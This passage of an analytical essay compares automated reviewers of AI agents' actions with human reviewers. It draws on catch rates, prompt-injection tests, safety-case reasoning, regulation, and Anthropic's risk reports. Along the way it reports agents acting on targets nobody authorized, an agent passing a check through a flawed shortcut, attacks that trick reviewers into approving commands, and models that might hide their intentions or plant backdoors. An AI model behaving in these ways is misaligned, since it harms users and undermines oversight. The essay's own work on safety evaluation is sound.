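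The March and August figures also came from different evidence, the first from 52 real dangerous actions and the second from the experiment in which 1,053 testers each saw one planted command. The automated reviewer missed 17% of the real actions and 11% of the planted commands, but this is not good evidence that it improved. With only 52 actions, the 95% interval for the March figure runs from about 9% to 30%. The planted commands were also "clearly dangerous", which many of the real actions may not have been.

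The 52 actions could not have supplied a human baseline anyway, because the employees' catch rate on them would partly reflect how Anthropic chose the actions. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or the danger had come to light afterwards. Employees had by definition caught every action they refused, so if half the set had come from refusals, their catch rate would have been at least 50%, however well or badly they usually review. The set also left out any danger that nobody ever noticed.

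Swapping the two comparisons shows how much depends on the baseline. The March version missed 17 in 100 dangerous actions, while the testers missed 86 in 100, so it would probably have passed the August test. The August version missed 11 in 100, so it would still have done worse than a reviewer who missed none. These rates were measured on different commands, but the gaps are large enough that improvements to the tool probably did not decide either verdict.

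Anthropic has not withdrawn the March verdict. Its November documentation still warns against replacing review with the tool for "sensitive operations". In effect, Anthropic uses the average user as the baseline for ordinary work and the careful reviewer for dangerous work.

In October, Anthropic announced that the automated reviewer would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps. The August figures are for Claude Code. Someone who uses an agent to manage email may read prompts more or less carefully than a developer does, and would face different dangers, so neither the 13.6% nor the 89% necessarily applies to them.

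### Expected misses per 100 dangerous actions

The table applies the results of the August experiment to 100 dangerous actions. The ideal reviewer's score is an assumption, because nobody has measured it.

| Who reviews | Dangerous actions missed | If the automated reviewer takes over | Verdict on the automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reviewer | 0 | 11 more get through | A regression |
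| Automated reviewer | 11 | – | – |
| Testers early in a session | about 83 | 72 fewer get through | Much safer than a person who has just started |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | about 95 | 84 fewer get through | Safer still than a person late in a session |
| Nobody | 100 | 89 fewer get through | Much safer than no checks |

There is no row for the best-practicable baseline because nobody has tested redesigned review on these commands.

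The testers did nearly as badly early in a session as late, so a company can justify preferring the automated reviewer by showing that its users resemble the testers, even if those users aren't exhausted.

The conclusion from the comparison with the ideal reviewer is less certain than it looks in the table. It holds if the reviewer misses fewer than 11 of these commands in 100, and a careful person might well manage that when the danger is obvious. But careful code reviewers miss a large share of faults, and even an attentive reviewer can't see a danger that the prompt doesn't show. Anthropic could measure how many commands reviewers miss by giving the same ones to experienced engineers with plenty of time and access to the project. Until someone does this, the conclusion should keep the qualifier "arguably".

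#### The average user and the careful one

A change that raises the average can also make things worse for some users. Suppose that 5% of users catch 95% of dangerous commands and everyone else catches about 9%, which gives the testers' average of 13.6%. Giving everybody the automated reviewer raises the average to 89%, but the careful users now let through 11 of every 100 dangerous commands instead of 5.

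Anthropic let users who had already chosen a different default keep it, which protects some careful users. But a careful user who had left the old setting alone would have seen a notice and then started new sessions with the automated reviewer. The claim about the average user supports changing the default, but not telling this user that the change made them safer.

#### More work, more chances for harm

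Misses per 100 dangerous actions also don't account for the total number of dangerous actions. Anthropic reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted the automated reviewer, its users submit about 25% more pull requests, though people who were already more productive may have been keener to adopt it. If the agent does 25% more work and proposes 25% more dangerous actions, the automated reviewer will miss about 14 for every 11 it would have missed before.

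That is still far below the testers' 83. But it could matter in a comparison with a good reviewer. A person who misses 12 in 100 dangerous actions is slightly worse than the automated reviewer on each action, but would let fewer through in total because the agent gets less done while it waits for the person's review. This counts against the automated reviewer only if the deployer cares about harm per month rather than harm per task.

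#### Better than nothing

An automated reviewer's advantage over no review depends on how much protection the agent has without a reviewer, so this comparison can be harder to win than it looks. In another test for the August announcement, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. In each scenario, an attacker used *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in content the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the automated reviewer on.

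Even without the automated reviewer, an average of only 0.09% of the attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. If this average covers the same three models, that is about 2 of 2,160 attempts, so the reviewer could have prevented only about two successful attacks.

OpenAI's product did worse in the same test, although its safeguards prevented more attacks. With no restrictions, 19.03% of attempts (137 of 720) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. With OpenAI's automated reviewer and sandbox, 5.83% (42 of 720) succeeded. A customer choosing between the products would compare those 42 successful attacks with 0 for Claude Code, and Claude Code is clearly better on that measure. Measuring what the safeguards add requires comparing each product with and without them. On that measure, OpenAI's safeguards prevented about 95 attacks and Anthropic's prevented almost none. Anthropic commissioned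 the test, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

None of these comparisons determines whether 11 misses in 100 is acceptable. Simon Willison, the developer who doubts that the tool can stop a malicious software package, agrees that it is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that 11% of the commands would still have run, and he would rather keep agents away from data and tools that can do harm.

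### A harder test without a human baseline

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the automated reviewer in April on requests that were easy to misunderstand. They wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Some named the exact target, while others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". A fixed rule used details such as the ticket number and the owner to determine which targets each request authorized, so the researchers did not have to guess what the user wanted.

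The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected something the user had not authorized. The tool let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81% (95% interval: 74% to 87%).

Some unauthorized actions got through because they were never sent to the automated reviewer. In 93 cases the agent edited a file inside the project folder, which Claude Code allows without review, and 51 of these edits were unauthorized. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the list instead. This happened partly because of how the researchers built the environment, but some real teams also keep the settings for live systems in project files.

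The automated reviewer did poorly even on the 160 actions it checked. It blocked 27 of the 91 unauthorized ones (30%) and 22 of the 69 authorized ones (32%). These rates give a d′ of about zero, compared with about 3.6 on Anthropic's data in March. Zero is probably too low, because the agent often retried blocked restarts one at a time, which multiplied the false alarms, and because the total obscures differences between tasks. When the agent was cancelling jobs, the reviewer blocked 15 of 32 unauthorized actions and only 6 of 57 authorized ones.

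Changing the test items also reduced the benefit over no review, from large in the August experiment to slight in this one, even though the baseline stayed the same. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without a reviewer and 42 with the automated reviewer.

Ji and colleagues did not test people on the same requests, so the 81% can't show whether the automated reviewer is better or worse than a person. The testers' 86% is not comparable, because the testers saw obvious dangers and these were subtle. People might do better here because they know which jobs are theirs, or they might do just as badly because a command to cancel one job looks routine. Testing this would require showing the prompts to people who know the jobs and wrote the requests.

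The published miss rates for the tool vary enormously, and only one has a human result beside it.

| Test | Missed by the automated reviewer | Missed by people on the same items |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data out (March) | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks (August, after the improvements) | 7% | Not measured |
| Clearly dangerous planted commands (August) | 11% of 1,053 | 86% |
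| Real dangerous actions at Anthropic (March) | 17% of 52 | Not measured |
| Ambiguous requests (April) | 81% of 142 | Not measured |

A company could quote almost any of these figures accurately and still mislead customers about what to expect in their own work. A customer that uses agents mostly to write new code might expect something close to the lower figures. The 81% is more relevant to customers whose agents tidy up shared servers, but Ji and colleagues warn against applying it to ordinary use because they deliberately put authorized and unauthorized targets side by side. They also tested the tool in April, with a single model running the agent, before Anthropic made most of the improvements described in August.

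Other automated reviewers' results also depend on the tasks used to test them. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran six existing systems on two sets of tasks. On one set, 14.8% to 21.2% of tasks ended in harm, depending on the system. On the other, which hid the harmful behaviour inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, 35.3% to 94.1% did. One of the six systems was Claude Code's automated reviewer, but with an OpenAI model making the decisions, so its results don't describe the product that Anthropic ships.

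An ideal reviewer could catch every hidden-harm task only by opening the file that defines the command or seeing what the command would do. Two projects can produce identical prompts to run "make clean", which deletes temporary files in one and the source code in the other, and a person who reads only the prompt can't do better than chance at telling them apart. The researchers' system runs each command in an isolated environment, shows a model the effects, and undoes the command if the model rejects it. With this system, 7.8% of the hidden-harm tasks ended in harm, and it blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

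### Users' approvals as the standard

OpenAI evaluated its automated reviewer, Auto-review, in April. To measure usability, Trębacz and colleagues ran it on actions from OpenAI's internal work that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. This measure treats the user's decision as the right answer, so any disagreement counts against Auto-review.

That assumption is reasonable for measuring interruptions. Most approved actions are harmless, so a reviewer that blocked many of them would be a nuisance. If all the disagreements were false alarms, Auto-review's false-alarm rate would be 0.9%.

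The assumption that users' approvals are correct fails when they approve dangerous actions by mistake, and those are the cases that matter for measuring safety. Suppose users approved 1,000 actions and 5 were dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 995 and score 99.5%, while a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. Auto-review's disagreements with users could include dangerous actions that they had missed, and the score would count these as errors. OpenAI says it built Auto-review partly because users approve commands without fully understanding them, so it can't consistently treat their approvals as proof that an action was safe.

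OpenAI based its safety claims on mostly synthetic cases rather than on the approvals. Auto-review stopped 90.3% of the cases in which an agent went further than the user had asked. This is close to the 89% in Anthropic's August experiment, but the similarity means little because the test items were different. The evaluation supports the claim that Auto-review catches most of these dangers with few interruptions, which would be a clear improvement for users who had turned off all restrictions. Because OpenAI reported no human catch rate on its cases, the evaluation doesn't show that Auto-review is better than the users it replaces.

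Auto-review's success rate against prompt injection depends on which attacks count as dangerous. It stopped 99.3% of attacks that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Including the remaining categories, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, lowered the figure to 90.2%. According to OpenAI, Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed. If they were right, some of these misses are disputed labels, and a careful person would have allowed them too.

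### Baselines in driving and in court

OpenAI hopes people will eventually be able to trust agents with the same permissions as employees. The natural baseline would then be the employee who would otherwise do the work, not the person who reviews it. Regulators of self-driving cars already face this comparison because the car replaces the driver.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds self-driving cars to the standard of a "careful and competent" driver, which is also the legal benchmark for human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. In practice, the standard is applied more strictly to cars, because a car must meet it before the government authorises the car for use, while a person who drives carelessly for a few minutes usually goes unpunished.

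This standard can conflict with the Act's other aim of making the roads safer overall. Suppose careful and competent drivers have one injury crash per million miles, drivers overall have two, and a self-driving car has 1.5. Replacing average drivers with the car would make the roads safer, but the car would fail the "careful and competent" standard. Anthropic's automated reviewer is in a similar position if careful reviewers miss fewer than 11 of every 100 dangerous actions.

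The government has not yet settled how to apply the standard. Its draft principles, published in June 2026, describe good driving behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions. The consultation closed on 9 September, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expected the final version to go to Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises official correspondence, reports that the government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027 and considers its standard consistent with the United Nations' approach.

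The guidance for UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane, models a driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk when another car cuts in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 19 metres in that time. A driver who first spent two seconds looking at a phone would travel another 33 metres. The model driver is ideally attentive but still has human reflexes, so some collisions remain unavoidable.

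Waymo's always-attentive model driver is similar. In 2022, Waymo's researchers put it into reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona, replacing the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model driver would have prevented 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's system 75%, but the difference is uncertain because the number of crashes was small. The real drivers prevented none, but only because the researchers selected fatal crashes. The set therefore can't measure how well actual drivers avoid collisions, just as a set of actions that employees refused can't measure how well employees review.

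Comparisons with actual drivers use crash rates. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 92% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt. These reductions look much larger than the advantage over the model driver. The measures differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but we would expect a bigger advantage over actual drivers.

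Researchers can calculate a crash rate for ordinary drivers from police reports and mileage records without running an experiment, but nobody keeps an equivalent record of the dangerous commands that users of AI agents approved.

Courts have faced the same choice of baseline in lawsuits where each side may have to search millions of documents for relevant ones. Software can learn from a sample that lawyers have labelled and then rank the rest. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, wrote that courts should not hold this method to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review, because that would discourage people from using it. The English High Court approved the method in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016), noting no evidence that it was less accurate than manual review. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More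 Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) found that manual reviewers identified about 59% of the relevant documents on average, while software-assisted teams identified about 77%. The rulings use manual review as lawyers actually practise it as the baseline, rather than a perfect search, and the study measured both methods on the same collection of documents. Only one study so far has made a similar comparison for automated reviewers of agents' actions, and it used clearly dangerous commands.

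## Safety arguments that rely on human review or on outperforming it

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for railways and nuclear plants, and AI companies now publish similar arguments about their models. In a safety case, human review can be a safeguard that stops dangerous actions, the baseline for judging whatever replaces it, or the standard for how much risk is acceptable. The same catch rate can be good evidence for one of these roles and misleading for another.

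### Which baseline fits which role

When a company relies on engineers to approve every change to a live database, its protection depends on the share of dangerous changes they stop at their real workload, so the right baseline is the actual reviewer. Suppose the company expects 20 dangerous changes a year. If it assumes that its engineers catch 95%, it will plan for one to get through. If they catch only 14%, about 17 will. If the company redesigns its review and measures a higher catch rate, it can claim that rate, because the redesigned review is then its actual review.

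When a company compares an automated reviewer with human review, the actual reviewer is again the right baseline, because that is what the company would be giving up. The company also needs the best-practicable baseline, because it could improve its human review instead of replacing it.

The actual reviewer is a poor standard of acceptable risk, because nobody decided that missing 86% of dangerous commands was tolerable. The ideal reviewer is a fair standard when there is little to review. A company can come close to that ideal for three database changes by finding someone to read them carefully. But no one can read 200 prompts a day with full attention, so best-practicable review is a more useful standard for routine actions. It should be paired with a limit on total harm, because even the best review a company can afford may let too much through.

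A safety argument can use human review as both a baseline and a fallback. Anthropic compared its automated reviewer with people, and it also falls back on them. Anthropic says Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so people take over in the sessions with the most blocks. If they approve as readily as Anthropic's testers did, they could let through much of what the automated reviewer had been blocking. OpenAI's product instead stops the agent after repeated denials.

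### From "better than people" to "safe enough"

A company that wants to replace its engineers' approvals might argue as follows:

1. At their normal workload, our engineers stop 14% of the dangerous actions we plant.
2. The automated reviewer stops 89% of the same actions.
3. The planted actions are as hard to recognise, and as harmful, as those our agents really propose.
4. Our agents will not propose many more dangerous actions after the change.
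5. The engineers' review does nothing else that we need.
6. Therefore, less harm will get through than now.
7. The harm that gets through now is acceptable.
8. Therefore, the harm after the change will be acceptable.

Anthropic's experiment is evidence for catch rates like those in the first two premises, but much weaker evidence that planted actions resemble real ones. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks as the miss rate on real traffic, and the same caution applies to planted commands.

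Even with perfect evidence for the first five premises, the claim "better than our actual reviewers" supports only the conclusion that less harm will get through. Calling the result safe enough also requires the seventh premise, that today's harm is acceptable, which comparing reviewers can't establish.

When human reviewers perform poorly, a company can more easily show that a new system improves on them, but it has a harder time defending the safety of its current one. If engineers miss 86% of dangerous actions and the company has still suffered little harm, dangerous actions must be rare or mild, or something else must be stopping them. That could be a good reason to accept the present risk. But the safety would then come from the agent's training or the sandbox, and the company would need to show that these will keep working after the change.

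A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If serious incidents happen independently at a constant rate, a company that has had none in two years can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.5 a year.

### When the agent does more work

The fourth premise is that dangerous actions will not multiply. The 25% increase in work considered earlier would use up little of the automated reviewer's advantage over the testers, but enough growth would cancel it. Suppose an agent proposes 100 dangerous actions a month and people miss 86.4% of them, as the testers did. With an automated reviewer that misses 11%, just as many get through once the number of dangerous actions has grown by a factor of

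86.4 / 11 ≈ 7.9

so that the agent proposes about 785 dangerous actions a month and the automated reviewer misses 86 of them. Because both reviewers judged the same 1,053 commands, we can put a 95% interval on the ratio, of roughly 6.6 to 9.3. The interval covers only chance variation in that experiment, not the difference between planted commands and real ones.

The break-even point falls quickly if the company is replacing better reviewers.

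| People's misses per 100 dangerous actions | Growth that cancels the benefit of an automated reviewer that misses 11 |
|---|---|
| 86.4 (Anthropic's testers) | 7.9-fold |
| 50 | 4.5-fold |
| 25 | 2.3-fold |
| 11 | None needed |

It also falls if real dangers are harder to recognise. If people miss 90% of them and the automated reviewer misses 30%, threefold growth is enough.

An almost eightfold increase is more plausible than it may sound, because replacing the reviewer also removes the limit that human attention placed on the agent's work. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. It doesn't necessarily do nine times as much work, since the interruptions were often short. But Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, told her that he usually has three or four sessions open at once, and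 that one agent worked from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m.

If a developer supervises one session for six hours a day and the agent spends a third of that time waiting for approval, the agent does four hours of work. If the developer then switches to running four sessions for six hours and another overnight for seven, the agents do 31 hours of work, nearly eight times as much. If every hour is equally dangerous, this increase removes almost all of the benefit. Newer agents may propose fewer dangerous actions per hour, which would raise the amount of work needed to break even.

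The developer also gets nearly eight times as much work done, so harm per task has fallen. Whether that makes the result acceptable depends partly on who bears the harm. A customer whose data an agent deletes gains little from the developer's extra output. A safety case should therefore state how much work it assumes, and the developer should review the case when its agents exceed that amount.

### Severity, shared errors and adversaries

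The break-even calculation treats all missed actions as equally bad. If some are worse than others, one reviewer can miss far fewer actions than another and still let through more harm. Suppose 99 of 100 dangerous actions would cost $1,000 each and the other would cost $1 million. A person catches 13% of the $1,000 actions and has a 50% chance of catching the $1 million one. An automated reviewer catches 90% of the $1,000 actions but has only a 20% chance of catching the $1 million one.

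| | Person | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions missed, on average | 86.1 | 9.9 |
| Expensive actions missed, on average | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All misses per 100 | 86.6 | 10.7 |
| Expected loss | $586,000 | $810,000 |

The overall miss rates are close to those in Anthropic's experiment, yet the automated reviewer is the worse choice. Nobody has shown that real reviewers differ in this way, and in the sessions that Anthropic graded for harm, manual approval did worse at every severity level. Anthropic also describes an internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and to delete training jobs that were using hundreds of processors. The automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. This shows that it can catch a severe action, but a few such cases can't establish how often it does.

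Severe actions need a separate test, and rare severe actions need a large one. If a reviewer catches all of 30 severe planted commands, the reviewer's true miss rate could still be almost 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 such commands without a miss.

Every copy of the automated reviewer may also make the same errors. Suppose the same dangerous command comes up at 1,000 companies. If each company has a reviewer that independently misses 11% of such commands, about 110 companies suffer harm, and it is very unlikely that more than 150 do. If they all use one model that always gives the same answer, there is an 89% chance that none suffers harm and an 11% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 110 in both cases, but harm to all 1,000 could overwhelm an insurer or a cloud provider that serves them all.

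Real reviewers fall between these extremes. A model reviews a different conversation each time, and people share blind spots too, like the pull request reviewers who overlooked the same kinds of vulnerability. A developer can also fix a model's shared flaw everywhere at once, which nobody can do for a thousand engineers. After Apollo's attacks, Anthropic improved the reviewer for all its users.

The agent and its automated reviewer may also make the same errors, especially when both come from the same company. If an agent misreads one instruction in 1,000 and the reviewer misses 11% of the resulting dangers, 11 in 100,000 instructions lead to harm. But if the reviewer misreads the instruction in the same way half the time, 50 in 100,000 do. A company shouldn't multiply the two rates unless it has measured the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes.

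A measured catch rate is even less informative when the reviewer faces an adversary. The rate predicts future performance only if future dangers resemble those in the test, and an adversary looks for dangers the reviewer misses. An attack that gets past a widely used automated reviewer once may work on many users. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated systems testing OpenAI's reviewer found ways to trick it into approving commands. They also warn that the reviewer does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a request look harmless or do damage without leaving the sandbox.

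Human reviewers aren't a strong defence against attacks either, because an adversary needs little ingenuity to get past someone who approves 97% of prompts. But comparing reviewers on accidental dangers doesn't show which one resists attacks better, so a safety case needs a separate argument about adversaries.

### Who answers for a bad action

The fifth premise is that the company needs the engineers' review only to catch dangerous actions. This is doubtful even when the engineers catch few of them, because their approval also identifies a person who can explain why an action went ahead. With an automated reviewer, an action may run before anyone has seen it.

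Users are still responsible for an agent's actions when the approval prompt is removed. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". He checks each command by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure, so he has the means to exercise that responsibility. It is less clear what a user could have done about an action that an agent took overnight, under a default setting that the vendor chose.

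Keeping a person in the loop does not necessarily solve this. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report on AI agents from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that companies often treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the means to supervise. These users risk becoming "moral crumple zones", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped.

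Passi and Singh give four conditions for effective oversight. Users need to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, control what it may do, and intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. In the systems Passi and Singh studied, developers mostly provided ways to intervene and sometimes ways to control the agent, but neglected users' need to know what it can do and see what it is doing.

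Their fieldwork included a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analyses. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer was within the permitted range and the agent passed. The researchers found the error only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

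An attentive reviewer who saw only the result would have approved it. Showing reviewers everything isn't a good solution either. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. They recommend that developers show users the few signs that reveal a failure while there is still time to act. Companies that deploy agents should decide who can halt them, revoke their access or demand a rerun, and give those people the time and training to do so.

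The report is good evidence that a person's presence doesn't amount to oversight. It contains no catch rates, so it can't show how much its recommendations would help. Passi and Singh also hold that human oversight will always be necessary because agents will always make some mistakes. But this only shows that something must detect the mistakes. The better argument for involving people is that someone has to decide which failures are tolerable and answer for that decision, which doesn't require approving each action.

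### The cost of an ideal that nobody meets

These objections all make it harder to replace human reviewers, which can also be dangerous. Suppose a company rejects an automated reviewer that misses 11 of every 100 dangerous actions because a careful person would miss only 5. No careful person is available, so the company keeps its existing reviewers, who miss 86. If its agents propose 100 dangerous actions a month, a six-month delay lets through about 450 more of them than the automated reviewer would have.

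It may also have made the company overconfident. If the safety case uses the ideal miss rate of 5% for its reviewers, it understates the number of dangerous actions that get through by a factor of 17. Managers who believe a person is checking everything carefully may give agents access to live systems, or see no need for a tighter sandbox. Review that misses most dangerous actions can then be worse than none, because a company that knew it had no reviewer would probably have taken more precautions.

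Companies also tend to notice an automated reviewer's errors more than a human reviewer's. A developer can run an automated reviewer on thousands of test cases and publish its failures, while a person's mistaken approvals look the same as correct ones in the records. The automated reviewer can therefore seem riskier simply because someone has measured its errors.

This is a decisive argument against using the ideal reviewer as the baseline and against crediting existing reviewers with ideal performance. It doesn't show that outperforming existing reviewers is enough for safety, because a company can adopt the automated reviewer without claiming that the result is safe. The company can switch today because fewer dangerous actions will get through, and still keep its agents away from the customer database. But if it cites the lower miss rate as a reason to give agents more work and wider permissions,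 the added risk can cancel the improvement.

### Two rules for accepting risk

Other industries have had to decide when a new system is safe enough, and two of their rules roughly match the actual-reviewer and best-practicable baselines.

French railways developed the rule *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "overall at least as good". It requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in service. Because the rule compares whole systems, engineers can accept more of one hazard in return for less of another. For the same reason, a signal that fails less often isn't enough if the new line has more accidents in total.

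Applied to agents, the rule would compare the total harm from agents under each kind of review, so it would account for growth in the amount of work they do. It would also become stricter over time. Once a company has adopted a reviewer that misses 11 in 100, the next version would have to match that reviewer rather than the people who missed 86 in 100.

But GAMAB assumes that the existing system is acceptable. This is reasonable for railways, because they have long accident records and the public has kept using them. People have been approving agents' actions for only a few years, and nobody keeps a comparable record of the resulting harm.

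Under British safety law, the standard is what can reasonably be done to reduce a risk, not how safe the existing system is. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers speak of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that "reasonably practicable" means weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. The employer must take a precaution unless these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

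The law concerns injuries, but the same reasoning applies to deleted files. Suppose agents propose 100 dangerous actions a year, each of which would cost $20,000 if carried out. An automated reviewer that misses 11 of them leaves an annual loss of $220,000, compared with about $1.7 million under today's prompts. The reviewer therefore passes GAMAB, which requires only that a new system be at least as safe overall as the existing one.

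Under ALARP, the company must keep looking for worthwhile precautions. Having someone carefully review the 2,000 actions a year that touch live systems might cost $10,000 and stop five of the 11, saving $100,000, so the company should do it. Reviewing the other 300,000 with the same care would cost $1.5 million and save at most $120,000. Since the cost is more than 12 times the benefit, the company could reasonably refuse.

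ALARP therefore leads to the same mix of automated and human review that Anthropic recommends, but for a different reason than the comparison with an average user does. It also shows why a safety case should include the best-practicable baseline even when the automated reviewer easily outperforms today's reviewers.

Some risks are too high to accept, whatever it would cost to reduce them. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, suggests treating a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable in almost all circumstances. There is no agreed equivalent for AI agents. Without one, a company could show that it had taken every reasonable precaution and still be running an agent it ought to switch off.

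### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain products, and systems used for sensitive purposes such as education and hiring. An ordinary coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it acts alone, but an agent that screens job applicants could be. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines.

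The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

Awareness is a weak requirement, given the earlier evidence that instructions don't prevent automation bias and that urging people to be attentive doesn't improve detection. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, worry that providers will think a warning in the manual is enough to meet it. They argue that because the Act's article demands effective oversight, it should require measures that make automation bias less likely.

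Their disagreement with the narrower reading is partly about baselines. A provider that only has to make good oversight possible can assume something close to the ideal reviewer, an overseer who reads the manual and has time to think, but if oversight has to work in practice, somebody must find out what the actual overseers catch.

The Act also misplaces the awareness duty, or at least assigns it too narrowly, by giving it only to providers. Providers control the interface and the instructions, but deployers, the organisations that use the system, control workload, staffing and training, which also affect automation bias. Deployers must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary support, but their duties don't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the law can plausibly be read to give deployers such a duty to the extent that they control the causes.

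Enforcement will be difficult in either case. One bad approval doesn't prove bias, since careful people also make mistakes, and for many decisions nobody can say what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine, for example, how quickly overseers made their decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also identifies effective oversight as hard to check with traditional compliance tests. Seeded tests could help, but they would work better for clearly dangerous actions than for judgements about fairness, on which qualified people disagree.

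None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the timetable updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, so the others could still include measured catch rates.

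### Human review in Anthropic's risk reports

AI companies also rely on human review in safety arguments about their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In some, the report argues that severe misalignment is unlikely, and in others that the company's safeguards would be likely, or "somewhat likely", to mitigate catastrophic harm if a model were misaligned. It includes pull request review among the "blocking interventions", along with sandboxes, automated blocking and security for the models themselves.

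Human review is a safeguard in this argument, so the relevant baseline is what Anthropic's reviewers actually catch. A low catch rate does little damage to the conclusion if the other safeguards are enough to support it without human review. Otherwise, Anthropic needs to measure how much its reviewers catch.

The measurement should use the kind of fault the argument is about. In another 2026 assessment, Anthropic considers whether a model might plant backdoors in code to help future misaligned models. In the code-review experiments described earlier, even developers told to look for security problems often missed ordinary vulnerabilities. A backdoor that a capable model tries to hide would presumably be harder to find. Anthropic's assessment also describes pull request reviews as "AI-assisted", so the measurement should establish what the person adds to the AI's review.

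A safeguard can weaken between one report and the next. In February, Anthropic listed informal monitoring during ordinary internal use among its safeguards, and employees who use a model all day may well notice when it behaves strangely. The automated reviewer is now the default for all of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, and employees who answer fewer prompts probably see fewer of the agent's actions. They may read the remaining prompts more carefully, so the net effect is uncertain, but catch rates and impressions from before the change are no longer good evidence of how much employees catch now.

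Outside review can't fill this gap if the reviewers see only the written argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August report for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version of it. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers with this kind of access can find a missing premise or a step that doesn't follow, but measuring how many bad pull requests Anthropic's engineers approve would require planting some and counting the approvals.
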